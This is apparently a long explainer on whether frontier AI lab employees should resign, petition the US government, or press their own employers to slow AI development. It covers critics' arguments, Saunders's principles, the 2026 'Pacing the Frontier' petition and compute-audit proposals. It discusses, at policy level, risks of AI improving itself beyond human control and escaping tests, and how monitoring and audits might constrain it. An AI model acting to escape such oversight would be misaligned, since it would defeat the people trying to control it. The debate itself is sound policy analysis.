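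*Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* (2025), by the AI critic Remmelt Ellen, argues that people who cared about safety have already made the race much faster. He writes that they rapidly scaled up OpenAI's GPT models, then started a "safety-first" competitor that actually competed on capabilities. He thinks each decision shortened the time available so much that nothing else they did could compensate. Ellen admits that he wrote a case against Anthropic, not a balanced analysis, and his conclusion depends on how fast AI would have developed without these people, which nobody can observe. But if he is even partly right, applicants should not assume that their concern about safety will make their work safe.

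### Talent and respectability

When a skilled researcher joins a frontier company, a university, government institute or campaign group goes without one. This is a loss even if the researcher's work at the company is harmless. Saunders warns that if all the talent goes to the companies, nobody else will be able to assess their work. He planned to help build that ability in government or civil society instead of joining another lab.

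Respected people and organisations also make the companies look respectable. In the discussion under his older post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Ellen complained that 80,000 Hours was advertising jobs at AI companies as "handpicked" ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems. He had sent its staff a list of doubtful vacancies. They removed one software engineering job, which looked more focused on capabilities than the original advert had, but kept others that he thought mainly helped the companies grow. A reader asked whether a charity known for doing good was improving the companies' reputations. Ellen said he would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" take these jobs, and that if the community withdrew its endorsement, its members would see that the work might need restricting.

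This is a gamble too. If the public did not react as he hopes, less careful people would be running the most dangerous projects and nothing would have slowed down.

### How the work changes the worker

Coxon spent three years on pretraining before he quit. He told Booth that it takes time to "fully internalize emotionally" that there is a decent chance of everything going wrong. His colleagues' fatalism suggests that people can sincerely believe their work might kill everyone and keep doing it, because their days are full of smaller problems they can solve. Ellen adds that working long hours among people on similar pay is bad for anyone's judgement about safety. When Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". His remark seems to fit this pattern,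 but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that he did not say why he was leaving.

Saunders doubts that people who have spent years building something and making it safe can think critically about its dangers. He describes a discussion at OpenAI about its draft Preparedness Framework, which graded risks up to a level called Critical. A model at that level might, for instance, do AI research by itself and set off an intelligence explosion. The draft did not say whether OpenAI would release such a model. A senior executive asked Saunders, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine a situation in which he would want to release one.

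People outside the companies have biases too. Someone who has resigned in front of 100 million people would be embarrassed to decide later that the danger was small. But exaggerating the risk from outside may delay progress by some years, whereas an insider who gets used to the risk could help to end the world.

These four arguments don't all require the same act. A pretraining engineer who worries about consent or about speeding up the race could refuse that work and move to another team. Moving would do much less to address the concerns about respectability and bad judgement, which apply to every employee, including the safety staff.

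### Saunders's eight principles

Saunders thinks that people caught up in a race should not simply choose whatever seems likely to have the best consequences, because their picture of the world may be wrong or their colleagues may have distorted it. He prefers rules that would also work well if they turned out to be mistaken, and proposes eight:

1. Seek the broadest and most legitimate authority for a decision that the circumstances allow. At a minimum, involve people who have no conflict of interest.
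2. Do not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Benefits of 1.1 times the costs are not enough, though ten times might be.
3. Have an exit strategy. Write down the conditions under which you would stop racing, and plan how you would do it. An AI company could stop making its models more capable and make them more reliable.
4. Keep accurate intelligence about the race. A rival who is close behind may have got there by copying you and be unable to overtake.
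5. Work out how bad it would be if your opponent won, and weigh that against the risks of racing.
6. Seriously try the alternatives, including negotiation, even if they seem unlikely to succeed.
7. Do not give power to people or structures that nobody can hold accountable.
8. Notice when you cannot uphold your own principles. Warning signs include bad decisions that nobody corrects and leaders who keep you in the dark. In that case, he thinks, "the safest default option is to just leave".

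The first seven describe conditions under which a decent person might stay, and only the eighth is advice to leave. Coxon's experience suggests that companies may struggle with the fourth. He told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

The second principle is the most demanding. In the illustrative figures for a careful company, each percentage point added to its chance of winning cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.15 points. To leave a tenfold margin, work that added one point to that chance could add no more than 0.015 points of risk by speeding everyone up. Nobody can estimate either effect that precisely, so in practice the principle rules the work out. Saunders also ranks the kinds of evidence a company might offer, from mathematical proof at the top to "vibes" at the bottom. Patching a dangerous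 behaviour without understanding its cause ranks near the bottom, because nobody knows how many similar faults remain. By Marks's account, researchers can nudge models but cannot robustly align them, which makes today's methods close to this kind of patching.

A supporter of the careful company could say that this standard is unfair, because refusing to build also has consequences, and nobody has shown overwhelming evidence for those. Saunders replies that when a failure would be unrecoverable, he fears the harm from acting more than the harm from not acting. His reply is sensible if refusing leaves the world as it was, but much less convincing if a rival is about to cause the same unrecoverable failure. Its strength therefore depends heavily on how well a company has followed his fourth, fifth and sixth principles.

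Saunders decided that OpenAI had failed his test. He felt its leaders had ignored changes he proposed, and the board's struggle with Altman in November 2023 destroyed his trust in the company's governance. He meant to leave quietly to avoid making trouble for colleagues who stayed. But OpenAI asked him and other departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose vested shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. The company took steps to undo these agreements after they became public.

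### Does safety work inside the companies do net harm?

Ellen argues that this case applies to safety researchers as well as pretraining engineers, for four reasons. First, safety researchers can't catch up, because they are looking for general ways to contain AI models while their colleagues keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. Second, their results also help the colleagues developing the models, since a tool for inspecting a model can help turn it into a product, and a study of a dangerous ability may inspire someone to build it. Third, managers under competitive pressure can order safety staff to do work they never agreed to do, and fire them if they refuse. Fourth, a company that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers.

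Ellen's first two reasons also apply to many researchers outside the companies. If nobody can invent a general method in time, an independent institute can't either, and companies can read a university's papers as easily as their own. These are reasons to stop the race, but they give safety researchers little reason to change employer. The other two reasons are specific to working for the companies. OpenAI reportedly broke a promise to give its safety staff computing power, which is some evidence for the third.

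An 80,000 Hours staff member replied to Ellen that a lab job, even one outside safety, can be the best career step for some people. The organisation has since become much stricter about jobs outside safety, but it still recommends some of the research that Ellen opposes. One commenter argued that companies may well build superintelligence whether or not safety people take part, so it is better for safety people to take part. The commenter wrote that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, and that an organisation will come to believe "this will kill us all if we're not really careful" more strongly if some of its people argue for it persuasively. The commenter even favoured capability jobs for worried people, because engineers may see more of what a company is developing and managers can easily dismiss a warning from someone whose whole job is safety. The attention Coxon received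 supports the point about warnings, although he got it by leaving.

Safety research may also matter most inside a company, because even an outsider's brilliant solution protects people only if a developer uses it. Someone has to adapt the method to the company's training process, test it, and persuade managers to accept the cost.

A rough calculation helps to show how large the harm would have to be. Suppose that outside researchers have an 80% chance of solving alignment if they get enough time, that a company has a 20% chance of solving it by itself, that the two chances are independent, and that one success is enough. The chance that somebody succeeds is then 84%. A new safety researcher raises the company's chance by 0.01 percentage points. This helps only if the outsiders fail, which happens one time in five, so the overall gain is 0.002 points. A loss to the outsiders matters only if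 the company fails, which happens four times in five. The job therefore breaks even if it costs the outsiders 0.0025 points, or a quarter of what it adds inside the company. In general:

largest acceptable loss = gain inside × (1 − outsiders' chance) ÷ (1 − company's chance)

If the outsiders' chance would grow evenly to 80% over 20 years, they gain four points a year and take about five and a half hours to gain 0.0025 points. A job that brings superintelligence forward by more than that does net harm. The limit is less strict than it sounds, because a company with 3,000 staff that brought superintelligence forward by three months would average only about 45 minutes per employee. An ordinary safety researcher could stay well within the limit, but a pretraining engineer who adds nothing to the company's chance of solving alignment does net harm by bringing superintelligence forward at all.

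The answer depends heavily on how much the researcher contributes, and also on the outsiders' prospects. A contribution of 0.01 points may be optimistic, since it implies that a hundred researchers would raise the company's chance by a full point. If each contributes only 0.0001 points, the allowance falls to about three minutes and the average job does harm. If the outsiders will run out of time and have only a 20% chance, the acceptable loss rises to 0.01 points, or about 22 hours.

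The calculation also assumes that the company would use the outsiders' solution. If a company without safety staff had only a 50% chance of applying it properly, the outsiders' 80% chance of finding a solution would become a 40% chance that one was found and properly applied. A team of insiders who raised the 50% to 60% would add eight points, far more than any plausible loss from speeding the company up by a few hours. Ellen could reply that a good enough method would come with instructions any competent engineer could follow, and that managers who wanted to cut corners would overrule the team anyway. On balance, his case is strongest against safety work that mainly improves the product or the company's image, and weak against putting other people's solutions into practice, as long as managers listen to the staff who do it.

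### Does quitting remove the most careful people?

An older forum post, *Do you work at an AI lab? Please quit*, tells lab staff that they are clever enough to see through the promises of a future without disease or suffering, that rushed projects like this one end badly, and that they can resign today with a short email. The post accepts that humanity would then not spread across the galaxy in the reader's lifetime, and says "that's actually OK".

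The post promises that if the reader quits, the disaster will not happen. That might be true if nearly everyone quit, but no single reader can make that happen. One commenter, who put the chance of AI killing everyone above 50%, still advised people to stay. He or she argued that a replacement would probably be almost as good at capability research and care far less about the danger, so it would be better to stay in the lab until many workers could demand a pause together. The author replied that the time for a pause was now, and suggested a strike. Another commenter complained that the post treated readers as if they secretly agreed with it and were lying to themselves, as a preacher might tell atheists that they already know God exists. That criticism is fair, because the OpenAI employee who considers the odds of extinction "tiny" may disagree without any self-deception.

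The worry that less careful people would replace those who quit is reasonable, but it holds only if careful employees act differently from their replacements. An engineer who fears extinction but trains the next model as well as an unworried colleague adds just as much to the risk. Careful staff reduce the risk when they object, refuse tasks, report problems or get conditions placed on the work. By Coxon's account, many of his colleagues were concentrating on their own work instead.

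Saunders's time at OpenAI is evidence for both sides. He and several others objected to the draft framework, and the company then committed not to release High or Critical risk systems unless it first reduced the risk. This would have been less likely if they had already quit. But the chief executive kept the final say, and by the time Saunders published his principles, many or all of those who had spoken up in that discussion had left. Their departure may have made the commitment easier to abandon. But they may have left because they could no longer achieve anything.

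Resignations can put pressure on the labs' leaders. According to Grayson, Coxon said at Stanford that the labs "only give lip service to slowing down" because they want to avoid a mass exodus. If he is right about their motives, the fear of losing staff already affects what executives say, and more resignations might also affect their actions. He also told technically minded students that they had about a year to contribute at the frontier labs before recursive self-improvement took over. Unless he meant this only as a forecast, it is odd advice from someone who had just quit.

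A company could partly test the fear that losing careful people weakens safety. It could anonymously ask new staff how dangerous they think the work is and whether they would object to an unsafe release, then compare their answers with those of the people they replaced. It could also count how often safety objections delayed or changed a decision before and after a group left. It would need to do the same count for similar teams that lost nobody, because people tend to leave organisations that are already getting worse. The fear would look justified if objections succeeded less often only in the teams that had lost people, and exaggerated if they succeeded just as often after the departures.

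Outsiders can't collect most of this, but an employee can start by listing the decisions from the past year that their objections changed. If the list is empty, their resignation would not make the company much less cautious.

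## The case for asking government to slow everyone

Six weeks before he resigned, Jacob Coxon signed a petition to the US government. Evan Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith also signed it, as did Joshua Achiam, who seems to think the danger is far smaller than Hubinger does. People who disagree that widely could sign the same petition because its only request was to the government, not to their employers.

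Many staff who want slower development also think, on principle, that government is the right one to press. They believe that persuading one company would achieve little, and that a private agreement among all the companies might be illegal and would certainly be undemocratic.

### Why go to the state?

A company that slows down alone risks losing customers, investors and staff to rivals that don't. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competition favours whoever is "willing to move fastest and accept the most risk". If he is right, employees who persuade their own chief executive to be cautious may only give the lead to a company whose staff never asked for caution.

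A government can bind companies that would never slow down voluntarily. It can also send in inspectors, which a rival cannot do. Experts told Nolan that the companies want neutral, government-backed rules because nobody would otherwise know whether a competitor had slowed down.

The US government has already shown that it can make AI companies hold back models. Nolan reports that in the two months before the petition, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But these measures only restricted who could use finished models. Recursive self-improvement would happen inside a company before any release, so a government that only regulates releases could miss it. When Brandon Houghton of OpenAI signed the petition, he warned that with rules for public models alone "we may slow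 access without slowing the frontier".

Companies could instead agree to slow down, but US antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a pact between competitors to limit output much as they treat price-fixing. A promise between OpenAI and Anthropic to train their next models more slowly could look like such a pact. Intending to improve safety may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding, which it said would lead to unsafe structures. The Court held that competitors cannot defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

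Antitrust law is an obstacle to a private slowdown but not an absolute bar, since rivals lawfully set technical standards together and a court might accept a narrow agreement about testing. A statute avoids the problem because each company is then obeying the law rather than following an agreement with its competitors. Rivals may also lobby for such a statute together, since American courts generally protect joint petitions to government, even for laws that would reduce competition.

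Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks. Their suspicion is reasonable, because executives who may lawfully meet to discuss how fast to train models could also discuss prices and customers, and a broad exemption would make them harder to prosecute. An exemption that covered only specified safety measures and required government officials to attend the talks would carry less of this risk.

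The argument from democracy would hold even without antitrust law, because a handful of executives would still be deciding how much risk everyone else should run and how long patients should wait for new medicines. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. OpenAI accepts at least part of this argument. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, it argues that democracies are best placed to steer AI because they combine innovation with public accountability and can correct their course through elections.

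In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of American respondents thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The poll figure doesn't show what they would give up for a slowdown. American voters also can't consent on behalf of everyone else who would bear the risk, which is one reason to seek an international agreement as well as a US law.

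### The Pacing the Frontier statement

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, is a few sentences long. Its signers write that AI could make the future dramatically better but may not. They say that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk AI's abilities will then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. Society may need the option to slow AI development, they argue, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world has no tools for slowing everyone together.

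They ask only that the US government support international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not call for a pause or a ban, or ask any company to slow down now. They do not mention extinction, and they do not say what the means should be, who would decide to use them, or how much danger would justify using them.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorsed the letter the next day, argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that this vagueness was deliberate. He thinks the letter's drafters won so many signatures by separating preparation from action, writing "pace" instead of earlier campaigners' "pause", and leaving the worst dangers unnamed. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge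 international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials.

The signers included some of the most senior people in the industry. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google, also signed. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that the models do more of his team's work every month. Mowshowitz noticed that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously absent.

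akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which a GitHub user of that name saved on the evening of the 28th, lists 1,134 signers. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total reached 1,224 the next day. By 30 July there were 1,273 "verified signatories", according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026), and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gives 1,324 on 2 August. Anyone can look up a named signer. But 267 people on the first day's list were anonymous, so outsiders have to trust the organisers that those people exist and work where the list puts them.

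Andrew Trask, whose estimates Mowshowitz reproduces, tried to work out what share of each company had signed by the first evening.

| Company | Signers | Staff, from LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The staff numbers are rough. LinkedIn counts people who name a company as their employer, which can include contractors and former employees but misses anyone without a profile. The Google row is the least reliable because its two columns may describe different groups of people. Its signers include a security executive from Google Cloud, while 10,219 is a small fraction of Google's whole workforce.

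The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is much too large to be explained by errors in the LinkedIn figures, though. OpenAI would need to have had only about 3,600 employees, roughly a third of Trask's figure, for its share to match Anthropic's. The low percentages are harder to interpret. The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, and all three denominators include recruiters and salespeople, who may not have heard of the petition on its first day. The 90% of Anthropic staff who had not signed by then did not necessarily oppose it.

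### What the signers wanted

Seventy signers had left public comments by that evening, and they wanted different things. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause. But David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment there, thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, listed the industry's aims and what is currently known about control, and called the enterprise "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do".

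Other signers were close to opposing a slowdown. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google expected pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Achiam hoped any new powers would not be "expansive or excessive". Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI, who called his endorsement conflicted, feared regulatory capture and distrusted governments with powerful technology. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, worried that many plans for a pause would put AI in the hands of a few people, and wanted time to design one that wouldn't.

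So the petition is good evidence that many people close to the work think a slowdown may become necessary and that nobody is ready to carry one out, but its 1,324 signatures shouldn't be counted as votes for slowing down. Jeff Klingner of Google valued it for another reason. He argued that coordination becomes possible once people at every company know that the others are worried too. A petition can spread that knowledge even if no politician reads it.

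Signing may have taken less courage than the list of signatories suggests, because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI was more tentative, saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta's staff had less support from their employer. On the day their chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

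### What the tools might look like

The petitioners left the tools for others to design. Lifland (2026) has since proposed one in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Companies would regularly report how they divide their computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer, and serving customers. Independent auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support.

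Lifland argues that nearly every kind of slowdown short of switching off the chips needs something like this, even if its rules never mention computing power, because a company could break almost any rule on unmonitored hardware. Suppose a treaty let a company with 100,000 chips use 30,000 of them for capability research. If the company hid another 10,000 from the auditors, it could do a third more research than the treaty allowed while its official reports showed full compliance. Finding hidden chips therefore matters as much as checking the declared ones.

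Auditors may have a technical shortcut for checking declared chips. Mowshowitz points to research suggesting that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced bit for bit if the company reports enough about how it ran them. An auditor could then repeat a small random sample of the declared work and see whether the results match.

A government could do all of this without believing that AI will kill everyone. Doing so would be useful even if the sceptics are right, because officials would learn how much of the companies' effort goes into automating research. An employee who wants to ask for something more specific than the petitioners did could start by asking for this.

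### Is the petition too weak?

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, called the statement decent "by the standards of 2024" but still too soft. He thinks its opening remark that a good future "is not guaranteed" is a strange way to describe an expert dispute over whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He objects that "to realize AI's potential" makes the technology sound like a good thing that needs a little care, and that "emerging risks" could mean either a model that breaks out of a test or machines that replace humanity. He also thinks the references to security measures and oversight make the problem sound manageable by ordinary means, when neither would contain a superintelligence that was improving itself.

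Soares would have preferred the signers to say that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He argued that "may" already kept them from claiming too much.

Mowshowitz prefers that sentence but thinks the word "stop" would have deterred many signatories. He also defends some of what Soares dislikes, arguing that security and oversight are necessary even if not sufficient, and that the reference to existing work on monitoring model releases was a way of pitching the idea to the White House.

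He is probably right about the signatures, since Hadfield and Sawyer would have had trouble signing Soares's version. But the soft wording lets a politician agree with every word of the petition, set up some audits, and reasonably claim to have done what the companies' own experts wanted. A second, blunter statement with 300 names might give Washington a better idea of how worried the most worried people are.

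The journalist Garrison Lovely objects to the goal as well as the wording. In *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, published in Obsolete, he writes that building a pause button was his main recommendation for most of his time working on a book about the industry. He dropped it when he decided that its main appeal was that nobody could object to it. The companies are trying to build machines that can do everyone's work, and he doubts it would mean much to "align" them in a world ruled by despots. He wants people to organise and stop the project, and he blames the industry for convincing Washington that nobody can stop it.

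If the danger is that researchers don't yet know how to control AI, a slowdown gives them time to find out, and it might eventually be safe to go on. Lovely's worry about power and work would remain even if the alignment problem were solved, so for him a delay only postpones the harm. But a stop would need much the same enforcement as a slowdown, since in both cases inspectors would have to find the chips and governments would have to trust the inspectors. He calls the petition a welcome step, and someone who shares his aim could consistently sign it.

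### Do the companies want rules that suit them?

Critics often suspect that large companies ask for regulation because it will hurt smaller competitors more. Amodei has proposed that the government should be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted this accusation on the day Amodei made the proposal. Karpf adds that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow.

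Whether a rule favours incumbents depends on how legislators write it. If safety tests cost $10 million per model, a company that spends $10 billion a year would hardly notice, but a start-up with $20 million could not afford to compete. A limit on how much computing power the largest developers may use for automated AI research would not affect the start-up, which would never come near it. Even that limit could protect the leader if it slowed every company equally and kept them in the same order. If it applied only to the most advanced systems, the companies behind could catch up, and Anthropic would have the most to lose.

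AI companies are also divided in their lobbying. Four days before the petition, Microsoft organised a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison counts 235 companies among its signers, including Nvidia and Amazon, with OpenAI joining later. Anthropic did not sign, though it said it had never advocated banning such models.

There is better evidence that companies resist rules that would bind them. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused tech companies of praising regulation in public while paying lobbyists to fight it. According to Axios, he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. This is a more serious problem for the petitioners than the charge that they want to crush start-ups. If their employers oppose binding state rules while endorsing an international effort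 that may never happen, the petition could serve as easy publicity for them.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, had a blunter complaint, which was that the companies "could just stop".

### Will Washington listen?

One of Mowshowitz's readers doubted that an open letter from employees would sway the US government. Such letters work when they put pressure on management, the reader argued, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return, but the government does not want to cede control of an important military technology to international bodies. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, found such letters very useful because politicians know they can't judge the technology themselves, and a credible public signal helps them justify acting.

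Government may also act too slowly. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote under the petition that the debate inside the company was whether AI would be advancing itself beyond human control in two years or in four. Ullas Gargi of Meta found hope in the treaty that saved the ozone layer, but governments signed that treaty, the Montreal Protocol, in 1987, 13 years after chemists published their warning about ozone-depleting gases.

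The Trump administration's early answers were discouraging. It had long argued that international governance of AI would put the United States at a disadvantage against China. On 6 September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed responsibly for much longer. Two days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI.

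The petitioners want the means to slow every country together. They agree with Bessent that it is unrealistic to expect anyone to stop alone, so he was rejecting something they had not asked for. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, also considers competition with China a much bigger problem than rivalry between American labs, but he sees that as a reason to start on an agreement. Bessent's objection would be a good reason to reject the petition only if China would refuse any deal or would cheat without being caught. Michael Thiessen of Google, another signer, wrote that China had indicated a desire to collaborate on safety. Nobody will know how far that desire goes until the United States tries to negotiate, and better inspection tools would make cheating harder.

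The administration's main response came on 29 September, when Trump and six companies, including xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to stop their systems from hacking without authorization. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding", but it sets no consequences for a company that ignores it (*Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, The News International, 2026).

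Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, and the accord mentions possible future laws. Amodei called the accord only "a start". It commits the companies to outside scrutiny, which a later law could make compulsory, but it still lets them set their own pace. The petitioners had said that arrangement could not hold under competition. Staff who petition Washington must also contend with their own executives' political donations. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

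In Congress, Representative Ted Lieu linked the petition to his proposed bill for an AI kill switch, and after Coxon resigned, Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause development. Among company leaders, Amodei wants an agency that could test frontier models and halt a dangerous release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind favours a body that reviews models before launch. The two executives' proposals deal mostly with releases, so they would leave Houghton's gap open unless they also covered models that companies use only internally.

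Amodei has since gone further than the petition he signed. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must improve its models more slowly, and Altman and Musk responded favourably. In November, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for legislation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

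Britain has been more receptive. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham's appeal of 30 November, calls on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warns that AI could soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. This is much closer to the international effort the petitioners wanted than anything in the White House Accord. But they had asked Washington to support that effort, and an agreement without the United States would not cover most of the frontier companies.

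Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham indicated these principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. Waiting would delay rules that Britain could make on its own. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Parliament could, without the consent of Washington or Beijing, require it to report how it uses AI to automate research.

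## The case for pressing one's own employer first

The staff who signed the Pacing the Frontier petition asked Washington for help but asked nothing of their employers. Some critics think that people who believe their work is dangerous should raise this with their employer before asking a government to step in, or at least at the same time. These critics can still accept that a law binding every company would be best.

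### Why start with the company?

The moral reason is that people are more responsible for what they help to do than for what they fail to prevent. A pretraining engineer at OpenAI makes OpenAI's models more powerful, but has no such connection to Meta's models or to the laws Congress hasn't passed. If a chemist found his factory leaking solvent into a river and wrote to his senator without ever telling the factory manager, his neighbours would be baffled, even though he may be right to want a stricter clean-water law. This reason would still apply if managers were somewhat harder to persuade than politicians. But an employee who stops contributing to a danger without reducing it has done little for the people it threatens.

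Companies can also act much faster than legislatures. Axios reports that Sam Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) to projects focused on alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Neither company had to wait for a vote, whereas the petitioners waited two months for the White House Accord, which is voluntary. A few months matter to someone who expects AI to start improving itself within two to four years.

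Staff probably also have more influence at work than in Washington. The 546 Anthropic employees who had signed by the first evening made up about a tenth of the company, but fewer than one in 600,000 Americans. Some of them run the work in question. Nicholas Joseph, who leads Anthropic's pretraining, has more say over its pace than any senator. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the co-founders, chief scientists and chief executive who signed, who had the standing to propose a date, draft criteria or a coalition.

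When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Dario Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If people who never joined a company can influence it, the engineers it already depends on should be able to as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals. Managers would find it harder to discount their own employees' criticism on these grounds, since people who criticise their employer are rarely trying to flatter it.

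Finally, asking others to restrain you while you carry on can look insincere. The AI Daily Brief reports that this was the most common criticism of the petition, and warns that outsiders who hear about "competitive pressure" will conclude that the companies don't want to stop making money. The criticism could make the petitioners less persuasive to a legislator who has to defend a costly law, even if they are right about the danger.

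The charge is unfair to some signers. A voter can support higher taxes without sending the Treasury extra money, because one person's donation achieves little and a law would make everyone pay. Dean Ball, one of the signers, said that he and most of the other signers he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Someone who wants to prepare for a slowdown but doesn't think it's necessary yet can keep working without contradiction.

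But the comparison with taxes works less well for people who think the danger is already extreme, since a taxpayer who keeps his money isn't putting anyone's life at risk. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the petition, very roughly estimated a 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction or worse. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz reproduces Thomas's list of uses for a slowdown, including much better interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), stronger controls on models, experienced independent auditors, and thorough investigations when a model misbehaves. Anthropic's managers could start on most of that without a new law. Thomas may well have asked them to. Critics of the petition sometimes forget that most internal requests never become public.

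### When may an employee go public?

Business ethicists have argued for decades about a related question, which is when an employee who sees a danger may take it outside the firm. The philosopher Richard De George gave the best-known answer in the early 1980s, partly in a paper about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision. He holds that staff should normally exhaust their employer's internal channels before going public. In his view, whistleblowing is permissible when the first three of these conditions hold, and obligatory when all five do:

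1. The firm's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to their immediate superior and made their moral concern clear.
3. The superior has done nothing effective, and the employee has then tried everything else available inside the firm, going to the board of directors if necessary.
4. The employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer of the danger.
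5. The employee has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the personal risk.

De George thought engineers had a duty to report their safety concerns to managers, but no duty to insist that managers accept them.

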